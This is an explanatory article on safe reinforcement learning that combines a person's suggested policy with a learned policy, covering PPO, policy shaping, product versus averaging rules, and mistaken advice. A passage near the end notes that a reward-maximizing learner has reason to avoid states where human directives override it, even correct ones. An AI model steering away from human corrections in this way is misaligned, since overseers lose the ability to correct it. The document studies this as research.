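# Combining a Human-Specified Policy with a Learned Policy in Safe Reinforcement Learning

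## Reinforcement learning, safety during training, and the role of a suggested policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Robotics is one of its main uses, and the trials there can do damage because a robot will fall while learning to walk or hit things while learning to drive. Safe reinforcement learning studies how to make such accidents rare or rule them out. One method combines two policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A person writes one using what they already know about the task, a neural network learns the other, and the machine's actions depend on both.

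### The learning problem

Suppose a small wheeled robot must cross a table, divided into squares, to reach a charger at the far end without driving over the edge. The *state* is the information the robot uses to decide what to do next, here the square it occupies. An *action* is a move one square north, east, south or west. Each move brings a *reward*, a number that scores the immediate outcome, for example −0.1 for an ordinary move, +10 for reaching the charger and −10 for a fall. An *episode* is one run of the task, which ends when the robot reaches the charger or falls.

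The *return* is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode. A robot that arrives on its eighth move collects 9.3, and one that falls on its third collects −10.2. Many formulations multiply each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay, so that distant rewards count for less. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$, and the *value* $V(s)$ of a state is the average return from that state onward under the policy. A square beside the edge therefore has a higher value if the robot moves carefully than if it picks moves at random.

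This set-up is formally called a Markov decision process. The state must contain everything from the past that helps to predict what happens next, as Lee (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*. A robot that keeps rolling after its motors stop violates this condition if the state records only the square it is on. Adding its speed to the state fixes this. Lee's example is a docking robot whose state is its distance from the station and its velocity, and whose action is any acceleration between two limits. When actions are continuous like this, a policy gives a probability density instead of a list of probabilities. The density is typically a bell curve around a preferred action.

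### Policy gradients and PPO

A policy-gradient method stores the policy in a neural network with parameters $\theta$, lets the robot act, and then shifts $\theta$ so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. Write $\pi_L$ for this learned policy, $J$ for its expected return and $G_t$ for the return from step $t$ onward. The direction of the shift is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_L(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

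that is, return times the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken, summed over the episode and averaged over many episodes. No model of the table appears in it. The probability of a whole episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the physical probabilities of the resulting motions; the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the physical terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$.

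Raw returns are noisy, so most methods replace $G_t$ with an estimate of the *advantage*, the return of an action minus the value of the state in which the robot took it. Subtracting the value leaves the average gradient unchanged and usually makes estimates of it less noisy. Suppose the robot is on a square beside the edge, where the policy gives each of the four moves probability 0.25 and the value is −4. It moves east and its return from that point is 6, so the estimated advantage is 6 − (−4) = 10. In the simplest version, with one adjustable preference per move and a learning rate of 0.1, a single update from this one lucky episode causes a large change, raising the probability of moving east from 0.25 to about 0.48.

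Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, exists to restrain such jumps. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare the new probability of each recorded action with its probability when the robot took it:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_L(a_t \mid s_t;\, \theta)}{\pi_L(a_t \mid s_t;\, \theta_{\text{old}})}.$$

With $A_t$ for the estimated advantage, PPO then maximizes

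$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\big],$$

where "clip" holds the ratio between the two limits and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. In the example, once the probability of moving east has passed 0.30 (a ratio of 1.2), that sample gives no further push upward. For a move with a negative advantage the push downward ends at 0.20. The minimum in the formula makes the clipping one-sided: if other updates have driven the probability the wrong way, the sample keeps its full corrective force.

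Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping, it was −0.39, largely because of one task where the policy ended far worse than random. Clipping stabilizes learning, but it does not strictly limit how much the policy changes, since a single large step can still overshoot the clipping range. Lee also warns that PPO's clipping does not guarantee safety.

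The policy-gradient formula holds only if the actions in the data came from the policy being trained. The gradient of $\log \pi_L$ equals the gradient of $\pi_L$ divided by $\pi_L$, so the update gives more weight to improbable actions. Under normal sampling, this weighting is correct because those actions occur rarely. But suppose a person steers the robot inward every time it reaches the edge, a move to which the network gives probability 0.01. The move then occurs a hundred times as often as the formula assumes, so it has a hundred times too much weight in the update. *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2018) notes in a footnote that even PPO diverged in tests when outside orders overrode its choices only slightly, but it gives no results for this.

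Algorithms with this requirement are *on-policy*. PPO trains on each batch of data for a few passes, using the ratio $\rho_t$ to account for changes in the policy since the data was collected, and then discards it. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn from actions that another policy chose. Q-learning, a standard example, estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After an action leads to reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, it adjusts the estimate towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which does not depend on the policy that chose the action. More recent off-policy methods such as TD3 and SAC store old experience and train on it repeatedly. This reduces the robot time needed, but Lee notes that stale data and repeated updates can introduce errors, and recommends PPO when fresh data is easy to collect, as in large parallel simulations.

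### Safety during training and safety afterwards

A finished policy is safe if the robot following it stays on the table, but safe training also requires the robot to stay on the table while it learns. A robot may fall a thousand times before it learns a safe policy. These falls are harmless in a simulator, but on a real table each one is a training violation, an unsafe event that happens while the robot is still learning. Simulation removes only part of the problem, because a policy may fail where the real surface, sensors or motors differ from the simulated ones, and correcting it then means learning on the real robot.

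Trial and error fundamentally conflicts with safe training. The policy gradient weighs actions by what followed them, so a robot with no other source of knowledge learns that a fall is bad by falling. One fall is also not enough for it to learn to avoid the edge. If the policy gives the fatal move a probability of 5% on squares beside the edge, the robot has a more than 99% chance of falling at least once in a hundred visits to such squares. PPO prolongs this exposure by limiting how much the policy changes with each batch. The clipped objective rewards reducing an action's probability by at most one fifth per batch, and at that rate the probability of a fatal move takes fifteen batches to drop from 0.25 to below 0.01. It never quite reaches zero, because the usual network policies explore by leaving every action some probability.

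The standard formal treatment is the constrained Markov decision process, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget $d$. If a fall costs 1 and everything else costs 0, a budget of 0.01 allows one fall per hundred episodes on average.

Limiting an average may be the wrong way to keep a robot safe. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes limits on an expected quantity, limits on a probability, and limits that apply in every state. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, object that most work on the constrained problem guarantees safety only once the policy has converged, or only in expectation, and that neither is enough when one violation can wreck the machine, as with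 a rover on Mars. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, tolerate poor returns while the robot learns but require the cost limit to hold in every episode from the start. Because their limit is on expected cost, it would not by itself rule out an individual fall.

Both groups must assume some prior knowledge. The rover algorithm of Murali and colleagues uses measurements to certify that a place is safe before entering it, and it committed no safety violations in tests on simulated grids and Martian terrain data. But it can't certify anything before the first measurement, so it needs a set of starting states already known to be safe. It also needs a known limit on how sharply safety can change from one place to the next. This method would work for the table robot if a sensor measured the distance to the edge, but not if the only signal were the fall itself.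 The prior knowledge that Wendl and colleagues assume is a cautious policy that is not very good at the task.

### The suggested policy

A *suggested policy*, written $\pi_H$, is a fixed policy that a person supplies and that gives an action, or action probabilities, for some or all states. For the table robot, it could be a single rule to move inward from any square beside the edge. This rule would never get the robot to the charger, but the learned policy can do that part. Writing the rule takes less effort than giving a demonstration. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, define advice as teaching that a person can give without carrying out the task. They separate general advice, which can be given before training starts, from contextual advice, which depends on the current situation. The edge rule is general advice, but contextual advice, such as a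 person calling out "left!", can be used in the same way once it is converted into action probabilities for the current state.

The suggestion works on the learner's actions, which matters for safety. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a person can influence a learner through the states it observes, the actions it sends out or the rewards it receives. Changing the rewards, as reward shaping does, can make a fall less likely next time, but Plisnier and colleagues object that a punishment given after an action cannot prevent it. Abel and colleagues describe the alternative in a grid world much like the table, with a reward of +1 at the goal and −200 in pits of lava. When the learner picks a move into a pit, a program standing in for the human blocks the move, leaves the learner where it was and still delivers a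 penalty at least as large as the lava's.

The person's knowledge can be approximate. Abel and colleagues consider someone whose estimates of the action values are wrong by at most $\beta$. If that person blocks every action whose estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the best estimate in its state, the best action is never blocked, and every allowed action is at most $4\beta$ worse than the best. The error bound must hold for every state and action, which is a demanding condition. Small losses can also still add up over many moves.

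Suggestions differ in how much choice they leave the learner. A *directive* puts all its probability on one action, so the learner must take it. A *soft suggestion* gives every action some probability (say, 0.7 for moving inward and 0.1 for each other move), so the learner can learn to overrule it. A bare prohibition falls between the two, giving zero probability to the move over the edge and treating the remaining moves alike. A mistaken soft suggestion only delays the learner, whereas a mistaken directive stays in force until the person removes it. However, a soft suggestion cannot rule out a fall, because it leaves the fatal move possible.

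The two policies must yield one executed action, and the policy that results is the *combined policy* $\pi$. One way to form it is to multiply the probabilities and rescale them so that they sum to 1:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_L(a \mid s)\,\pi_H(a \mid s)}{\sum_b \pi_L(b \mid s)\,\pi_H(b \mid s)}.$$

If the edge is to the north and the network gives north, east, south and west probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a suggestion that only forbids north changes these to 0, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, keeping the network's ranking of the other moves.

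If actions are continuous, a designer can instead average the suggested action $a_H$ and the network's action $a_L$. The executed action is $w\,a_H + (1-w)\,a_L$, where the weight $w$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the network's action is to steer 20 degrees towards the edge and the suggested action is to steer 40 degrees away from it. With $w = 0.5$, the robot steers 10 degrees away from the edge. With $w = 0.25$, it steers 5 degrees towards the edge, so averaging with a safe action does not guarantee a safe result.

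The remaining way is to hand over control. The learned policy acts alone inside a safe region of states chosen by the designer. Outside that region, a fixed recovery controller takes over completely and steers the system back. A forecast can also trigger the handover. In the method of Wendl and colleagues, the cautious policy takes over as soon as the cost so far in the episode plus a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost reaches the budget.

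Najar and Chetouani trace the idea of a machine that takes advice to John McCarthy's 1959 proposal for an "Advice Taker". The idea developed within reinforcement learning in the 1990s. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (1996), Maclin and Shavlik let an observer write instructions in a simple programming language, built them into the network that estimated action values, and let further learning refine them. They found that good advice raised the expected reward at any stage of training. In *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2006), Fernández and Veloso applied the outside influence to the choice of action. Each time it acted, their learner could follow its current policy, explore at random, or follow a policy learned earlier on a similar task. Griffith and colleagues added the multiplication rule in 2013, under the name of policy shaping, for a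 learner that estimated action values. In 2018, Plisnier and colleagues extended the rule to policy gradients by moving the multiplication inside the network, so that the executed actions come from the distribution that the gradient formula assumes.

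## Turning human knowledge into a suggested policy

To multiply two policies, a program needs the probability that $\pi_H$ assigns to each action in the current state. People seldom express their knowledge as probabilities. They write rules, tune controllers, call out instructions, or approve or disapprove of what the robot has just done. A designer must convert this input into probabilities and decide which probabilities to use in states where the person has no opinion.

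### Rules and the states they cover

An if-then rule can cover a whole task or only part of it. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule that covers all of Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out. The rule is to accelerate in the direction of travel, and to pick a direction at random when the car is standing still. The rule's author must understand that rocking builds speed, but doesn't need to know the car's mass. The edge rule for the table robot covers only the squares along the border, and it takes less insight to write because its author only has to recognize danger.

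For a square with the edge to the north, the person's input becomes one of these rows:

| Input | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive: move south | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soft suggestion: prefer south | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Prohibition: never north | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| No opinion | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The uniform row has no effect on a product, because multiplying every probability in $\pi_L$ by 0.25 and rescaling gives $\pi_L$ back. Plisnier and colleagues use it for every state without advice. If a designer averages the two distributions instead, the uniform row makes the robot's moves more random. Setting $w = 0$ in states without advice avoids this.

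The 0.7 in the soft suggestion is a guess. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, derive such numbers from how certain the person is. In their running example a vehicle crosses a frozen lake of square tiles, some of them holes. The person rates tiles instead of moves, for example −2 for a hole and +2 for the goal, and the program adjusts the moves that lead onto the rated tile from its neighbours. One rating can therefore affect several states. Each piece of advice becomes a belief $b$, a disbelief $d$ and an uncertainty $u$ that add up to 1, and the probability is

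$$P = b + a\,u,$$

where $a$ is the probability before any advice. With four moves and $a = 0.25$, a fairly sure advisor ($b = 0.8$, $u = 0.2$) raises a move to 0.85, and a hesitant one ($b = 0.2$, $u = 0.8$) raises it to 0.40. Complete uncertainty leaves it at 0.25.

### Controllers and continuous actions

A classical controller is a formula that computes an action from measurements. For example, it might steer a machine back towards a line in proportion to its distance from the line. Writing a controller takes more knowledge than writing the edge rule, because the author must know how the machine responds to commands, but the controller supplies an action in every state within its working range.

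That single action is a directive. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, turn it into a distribution by adding Gaussian noise:

$$a = \text{clip}\big(\mu(s) + \varepsilon,\ a_{\min},\ a_{\max}\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the controller's action and "clip" keeps the result within the machine's limits. Suppose the table robot's controller steers 2 degrees towards the centre line for every centimetre of distance from it, with limits at 45 degrees either way. At 10 centimetres $\mu$ is 20 degrees, and with $\sigma = 5$ about 95% of the samples fall between 10 and 30 degrees. As $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, the suggestion approaches a directive. A neutral suggestion needs a uniform density over the allowed range, because with a very large $\sigma$ clipping puts most of the samples at the two limits.

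Lim and colleagues use controllers because writing a rule for every state is impractical in complex environments. They train a neural network to imitate the controller and use the network's output as $\mu(s)$. In a second version, the network also outputs a separate $\sigma$ for each state, so the suggested policy could allow less variation near the edge of the table than in the middle. A controller that keeps the robot on the table may fail to do so when random noise is added to every action. Lim and colleagues assume that the noisy policy stays within safe states, but concede that in practice it has a small probability of leaving them.

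### Estimating a policy from approval

The survey by Najar and Chetouani describes several forms of advice on single steps. An instruction specifies the next action, a correction specifies the action the learner should have taken, and an evaluation only expresses approval or disapproval of the last action. An instruction converts directly into a row like those in the table, and a correction converts into a row for the previous state. Both require the person to know the right action, while an evaluation only requires recognizing a good one. However, an evaluation carries less information. Bignold and colleagues point out that choosing one of eight actions conveys three bits, while a yes or no conveys one.

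Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), worked out how to turn approvals into probabilities. Suppose each label is correct with probability $C$, which they call the consistency of the feedback, and an action has received $p$ approvals and $q$ disapprovals. If the action is good, the probability of those labels is $C^p(1-C)^q$. If it is bad, the probability is $(1-C)^p C^q$. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule divides the first by the sum of the two. The common factors cancel, and only the net number of approvals $n = p - q$ remains:

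$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^n}{C^n + (1-C)^n}.$$

Two net approvals from a person with $C = 0.9$ give $0.81/(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988$. With $C = 0.6$ they give $0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.692$. An action without labels stays at 0.5. If $C = 0.5$, every action stays at 0.5 because the person labels at random.

These numbers do not yet form a policy, since each action has its own probability of being good. If the person with $C = 0.9$ has approved of moving south twice and has not labelled the other moves, rescaling 0.988, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 gives south a probability of only 0.40. Approval can never do more than double an action's probability relative to an unlabelled one, whereas disapproval can push it almost to zero. Griffith and colleagues therefore add the assumption that each state has exactly one best action. Praise for one move then counts against the others, and the weight of action $a$ becomes

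$$C^{\,n_a}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a} n_j}.$$

South now gets 0.81 and each other move 0.01, or 0.96 and 0.01 after rescaling. The assumption is strong, because many tasks have several equally good moves. Griffith and colleagues made it true in their experiments by adding a small penalty to every optimal move except one.

The formula also treats labels as independent. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) notes that a person who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again. If a person made the same mistake five times, the formula with $C = 0.9$ would give a probability of 0.99998 that the mistaken judgment was correct.

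Griffith and colleagues tested the method on very small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the teacher. They measured the gain over unaided learning as a share of the maximum possible reward. Correct labels at every step gave gains of 0.77 and 0.45, while correct labels at one step in ten gave no gain (−0.01 and 0.02). Labels at every step that were right only 55% of the time still gave gains of 0.21 and 0.16, probably because the learner received many labels for the same action. A hundred such labels on one good action leave about ten net approvals, for which the formula gives 0.88. In a large task, the learner would not receive that many labels for one action because it seldom returns to the same state.

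The designer also has to estimate $C$. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 wasted nearly all of the feedback. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in both games, but it means treating a single label as certain. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating $C$ can lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is rare.

Counting labels fails when states are continuous, because the same state never recurs exactly. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz train a network on the labels so that feedback in one state also informs the estimates for similar states. *CueLearner* (2025) describes the same approach for other kinds of advice, using an auxiliary policy that imitates the teacher. It also proposes relative feedback, in which the person indicates how to improve an action without having to name the best one.

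### Logic rules and language models

Rules can refer to objects and relations instead of raw measurements. *BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) uses such rules in Atari games. In Seaquest, where a submarine collects divers and must not run out of oxygen, one rule is to go up if the oxygen is empty and another is to go left if a diver is to the left. Each condition has a truth score between 0 and 1. The oxygen score is a smooth function of the remaining supply, so the suggestion changes gradually. Each rule also has a weight, 0.73 for the oxygen rule and 0.31 for the diver rule, and the rule-based policy combines the scores and weights into a probability for each action.

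The language model GPT-4o drafted the rules. It used a description of the task and of the objects the program can detect to propose the conditions, write rules that use them, and write the Python functions that compute the truth scores. It followed the pattern of an example rule set from an earlier system. The person therefore has to describe the task but not program it, though something must still extract the objects from the screen. Training then adjusts the rule weights, so the suggested policy is not entirely fixed. Shindo and colleagues consider quick reactions and subtle movements hard or impossible to express in logic, so they leave those to a neural policy. BlendRL sets the relative weights of the neural and logic policies in each state.

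A plausible rule can still make learning worse. In Kangaroo, a game of climbing from floor to floor, a trained BlendRL agent has a rule to go up when the player is on a ladder on the same floor. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment with nearly the same advice, "whenever you are on a ladder, go up", in a simple version of the game without threats. The learner found near-optimal policies on its own, and the advice made learning significantly worse. The two systems differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but a rule's plausibility appears to be weak evidence that it will help.

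### Building the rules into the network

Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, use a person's rules as the starting point of the learned policy instead of keeping them beside it. The person supplies a decision tree, and each check in the tree becomes a unit of a network called a ProLoNet:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(v \cdot x - c)}}.$$

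The vector $v$ selects the measurement to check, $c$ is the threshold, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the unit switches. The worked example is cart-pole, in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The rule is to move left if the cart is right of centre and right otherwise, so $v$ selects the position and $c = 0$. With $\alpha = 1$ and the cart 2 units right of centre, $D = 0.88$, so the network moves the cart left with probability 0.88 and right with probability 0.12. The formal definition adds a final softmax, which would change these probabilities to 0.68 and 0.32, but the worked example omits it. In a larger tree, the network multiplies the probabilities along the path to each leaf.

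PPO then trains the vectors, the thresholds, the sharpness and the action preferences at the leaves. The rules become the initial value of $\pi_L$, and no separate $\pi_H$ remains, so training can correct and extend the rules. In the full game of StarCraft II, the untrained ProLoNet won 11 to 14% of its games against the built-in opponents. After training, it won every game against the two easiest opponents, 82% against the medium one and 26% against the hard one. An agent that first imitated the same rules and then learned by reinforcement never won.

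The drawback is that nothing prevents learning from changing the rules. If a designer stored the table robot's edge rule this way, a batch of misleading returns could shift its threshold or lower the probability of moving inward, and no outside policy would override the result. Silva and Gombolay ran into harmful updates in the full StarCraft game. They checked each update and undid it if it had reduced the chance of winning. On a real robot, that check would require trying out the worse policy.

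Silva and Gombolay also tested mistaken rules by flipping the sign of randomly chosen parameters before training. In a StarCraft combat exercise, a 5% flip rate cut the average reward from 8.9 to 5.1, far above the −1.3 of a random start. In a simulated moon landing, it cut the average from 86 to 50, no better than the 55 of a random start. They call the method robust to poor initialization in the moon landing, but from these results it appears that a few errors there can cancel the benefit of the rules.

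People without training in the method can supply usable trees. Fifteen participants, mostly computer science students, assembled rules for two drones tracking wildfires, in sessions of about 45 minutes. Before any learning, the median score was −23, compared with −87 for a random start. After learning, it was −7.9, compared with −52 for the random start. The interface offered ready-made conditions such as "Fire 1 is to my west", so the participants did not have to work out which facts mattered.

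### Wrong, late and missing advice

Advice given during training depends on a person's attention. Bignold and colleagues explained the solution to Mountain Car to twenty students, then asked them to help a learner. Ten suggested moves and ten judged the learner's last move, all with half a second to answer at each step. If no answer came in time, the learner carried on alone. The students suggesting moves answered almost twice as often and were more accurate, even though judging is supposed to be easier. The study had ten people per group, two directions to choose from and one episode each, so the result may not carry over to harder tasks.

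If a person takes half a second to judge an action, a robot that chooses ten actions a second has taken five more by the time the feedback arrives, and a late "wrong" is then applied to a later action. Griffith and colleagues assume that every label refers to the action just performed and leave delays to future work. Cederborg and colleagues avoided the problem by showing 26 people recorded Pac-Man games that paused after every move. Even so, the participants gave no feedback 30% of the time on average.

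A designer has to decide how to interpret silence. Treating it as approval improved learning in that study, even when the experimenters had told participants that Pac-Man would take silence as criticism. This is partly because the recordings showed better play than random moves, so approving everything in them also worked better than disapproving everything.

Human judgement was otherwise better than simulated judgement. On one board, the average score over a thousand games was 354 without advice, 372 with advice from a program and 413 with advice from people. The program marked every departure from a single winning strategy as wrong, while people accepted several ways to win. Cederborg and colleagues assumed rather than measured human accuracy, setting $C$ to 0.7 for everyone.

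Repeated requests for advice bore and frustrate people, according to earlier studies described by Bignold and colleagues. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* limits these requests to states where the learner's action probabilities are most even, which improved learning in a block-stacking task.

When a mistaken instruction becomes a directive, the learner can sometimes plan around it. Plisnier and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other leads to the second state. There, the right action gives 10 and the wrong one gives -10, but a mistaken directive forces the wrong one. A policy gradient learner learns from the returns it actually receives, so it learns to take the 1 and avoid the second state. Q-learning values the second state at 10, the reward for its best action, so it keeps entering that state and losing 10.

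## Multiplying the action probabilities of the two policies

The damage from a wrong instruction depends on how the program combines the two policies. Under the product rule, the program multiplies each action's probability under the learned policy, $\pi_L(a)$, by its probability under the human-specified policy, $\pi_H(a)$, and rescales the results to sum to 1, giving $\pi(a) = \pi_L(a)\,\pi_H(a) / \sum_b \pi_L(b)\,\pi_H(b)$.

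Suppose a version of the table robot can go forward, turn left or turn right, and its network gives these actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The person prefers a right turn and supplies probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The products are 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07, and dividing by their sum, 0.19, gives a combined policy of about (0.32, 0.32, 0.37). If the person instead forbids going forward and has no other preference, they supply (0, 0.5, 0.5) and the combined policy is (0, 0.75, 0.25).

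Only the ratios between the numbers in the suggestion matter. The network makes forward 6 times as likely as right, and the first suggestion makes right 7 times as likely as forward, so the result has right and forward in a ratio of 7 to 6. A designer could therefore write the suggestion as (1, 2, 7) and get the same policy, or use a row of ones to express no opinion.

Griffith and colleagues justify multiplication as the Bayes-optimal way to combine probabilities from conditionally independent sources. If two sources each give the same one of two actions a probability of 0.7, their combined probability for it is 0.84 after renormalizing, because each source adds evidence. In their method, both factors estimate the probability that an action is optimal. A policy-gradient network does not estimate that probability, so the Bayesian argument does not apply to it. The reasons for multiplying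 there are practical. The rule is simple, a suggestion that favors no action has no effect, and an action that either policy gives zero probability is never chosen.

### The suggestion as an addition to the logits

Most networks with discrete actions produce a score $z_a$ for each action, called a logit, and convert the scores to probabilities with a softmax, $\pi_L(a) = e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. Since $\pi_H(a) = e^{\log \pi_H(a)}$, multiplying by the suggestion adds a term to the exponent, and the network's own denominator cancels:

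$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\,z_a + \log \pi_H(a \mid s)}}{\sum_b e^{\,z_b + \log \pi_H(b \mid s)}}.$$

The product rule is therefore the same as adding $\log \pi_H$ to the logits. In the first example it adds −2.30 to forward, −1.61 to left and −0.36 to right. A zero probability becomes minus infinity, which no finite logit can offset.

Directed Policy Gradient, the method of Plisnier and colleagues, builds this multiplication into the network. The state passes through a hidden layer of 100 units to an output layer with one score per action. The network multiplies these scores by $\pi_H$, divides the products by their sum, and samples the executed action from the resulting distribution. Because the network applies $\pi_H$ after its last trainable layer, it does not have to learn how to interpret the advice.

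Their output layer uses a sigmoid instead of a softmax, so the logit formula does not describe it exactly. A sigmoid limits each action's score separately to between 0 and 1, so the network can override a strong suggestion only by lowering the suggested action's score. If the suggestion favours a wrong action by 99 to 1, that action's score must fall to 1/99 or lower for the right action to be as likely.

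### Averaging the probabilities instead

A designer can also take a weighted average, $\pi = w\,\pi_H + (1-w)\,\pi_L$. This amounts to tossing a weighted coin before each move to decide which policy chooses it. The table compares the two rules for the network above, with $w = 0.5$:

| Suggestion (forward, left, right) | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer right: (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | (0.32, 0.32, 0.37) | (0.35, 0.25, 0.40) |
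| Never forward: (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.75, 0.25) | (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) |
| Directive, right: (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.30, 0.15, 0.55) |
| No opinion: (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.47, 0.32, 0.22) |

Averaging lets the robot go forward 30% of the time even though the person has forbidden it. When statisticians combine expert forecasts, they call averaging linear pooling and the multiplicative method logarithmic pooling. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that any member of a logarithmic pool with nonzero weight can veto an outcome by giving it zero probability, but a member of a linear pool cannot.

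Low probabilities also affect a product more than an average, even when they are not zero. Suppose the network gives (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) and the suggestion gives (0.49, 0.02, 0.49). Each gives a low probability to a different turn, and both give 0.49 to going forward. The average gives forward 0.49, but the normalized product gives it 0.92. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this as an advantage of logarithmic pooling, and notes that it typically predicts better than averaging on real data. However, that evidence is about forecasts, which do not affect what data the forecaster sees next, whereas an agent's actions do.

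Logarithmic pooling differs from the plain product only in that it raises each distribution to a power equal to its weight, with the weights summing to 1. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), pooling (0.001, 0.999) with (0.5, 0.5) at equal weights gives about (0.03, 0.97). The plain product would leave the first distribution unchanged. Equal-weight pooling therefore shares a drawback of averaging, in that a person with no opinion makes the robot's moves more random.

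Averaging also limits what the learner can correct. If a suggestion gives a wrong action a probability of 0.99 and $w = 0.5$, the robot takes that action at least 49.5% of the time, however well the network has learned. Under the product rule, the network can push the probability arbitrarily close to zero. *The Actor-Advisor* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2019), the successor to Directed Policy Gradient, adds that the product rule does not require the designer to choose a probability for the coin toss. The designer still has to decide how sharp the suggestion should be, since a suggestion of 0.99 is much harder to overrule than one of 0.7.

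### Wrong directives

Plisnier and colleagues claim that a policy-gradient learner can ignore bad advice. For directives, their evidence is the two-state example from the end of the previous section, where a mistaken order in the second state turns a reward of 10 into −10. The policy-gradient learner avoids that state and takes the reward of 1 available in the first, while Q-learning keeps entering the second. The example also includes SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but updates its estimates with the value of the action taken next instead of the best action. SARSA estimates the value of entering the second state as −10, so it also avoids that state.

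The policy-gradient learner follows the advice whenever it is in the second state, but it has learned to avoid that state. It therefore gets 1 instead of the 10 it could get without the advice. If the first state led only to the second, the learner would get −10 in every episode, however long it trained.

The result for Q-learning also depends on when the directive applies. Q-learning learns the second state's value of 10 by trying the right action there, and a directive that applies in every episode prevents this. The estimate for that action then stays at its starting value. If that value is 0, Q-learning estimates the value of entering as 0, which is less than the certain 1, so it stays out as well. It keeps entering only if it learned the value of 10 before the directive began or in episodes when the person was absent.

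Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove the general result that if Q-learning keeps experiencing every action in every state, it converges to the policy that would be best without overrides, whereas a learner that maximizes total reward takes the overrides into account. The drawback is that a reward-maximizing learner has a reason to avoid states where a directive lowers its reward, even when the directive is correct.

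Occasional mistakes do less harm. If the person gives the wrong order on a fraction $q$ of visits to the second state, and the learner otherwise picks the right action there, the average return from entering is $10(1-q) - 10q = 10 - 20q$. This exceeds 1 when $q$ is below 0.45. A person who gives the wrong order one time in five would reduce the return from 10 to 6, and the learner would still enter.

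### Wrong soft suggestions

For soft suggestions, Plisnier and colleagues use a single state with two actions that pay 1 and 0. The suggestion is (0.01, 0.99), which strongly favours the worthless action. They first consider a value-based learner that explores by picking the worse action with a small probability $\epsilon$. After multiplication, the probability of the worse action is

$$\frac{0.99\,\epsilon}{0.01 + 0.98\,\epsilon}.$$

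The probability of the worse action is 9% for $\epsilon = 0.001$ (reported as 10%), 50% for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 92% for $\epsilon = 0.1$. Even a little exploration can therefore lead the agent to follow the bad advice often. A designer could prevent this by adding the random exploration after the multiplication, which would keep the probability of the worse action close to $\epsilon$.

A policy-gradient learner has no separate exploration step. Plisnier and colleagues argue that its policy becomes deterministic once it has converged, so $\pi_L = (1, 0)$ and its normalized product with (0.01, 0.99) is also (1, 0). They are right about the limit, but do not address how long the learner takes to converge.

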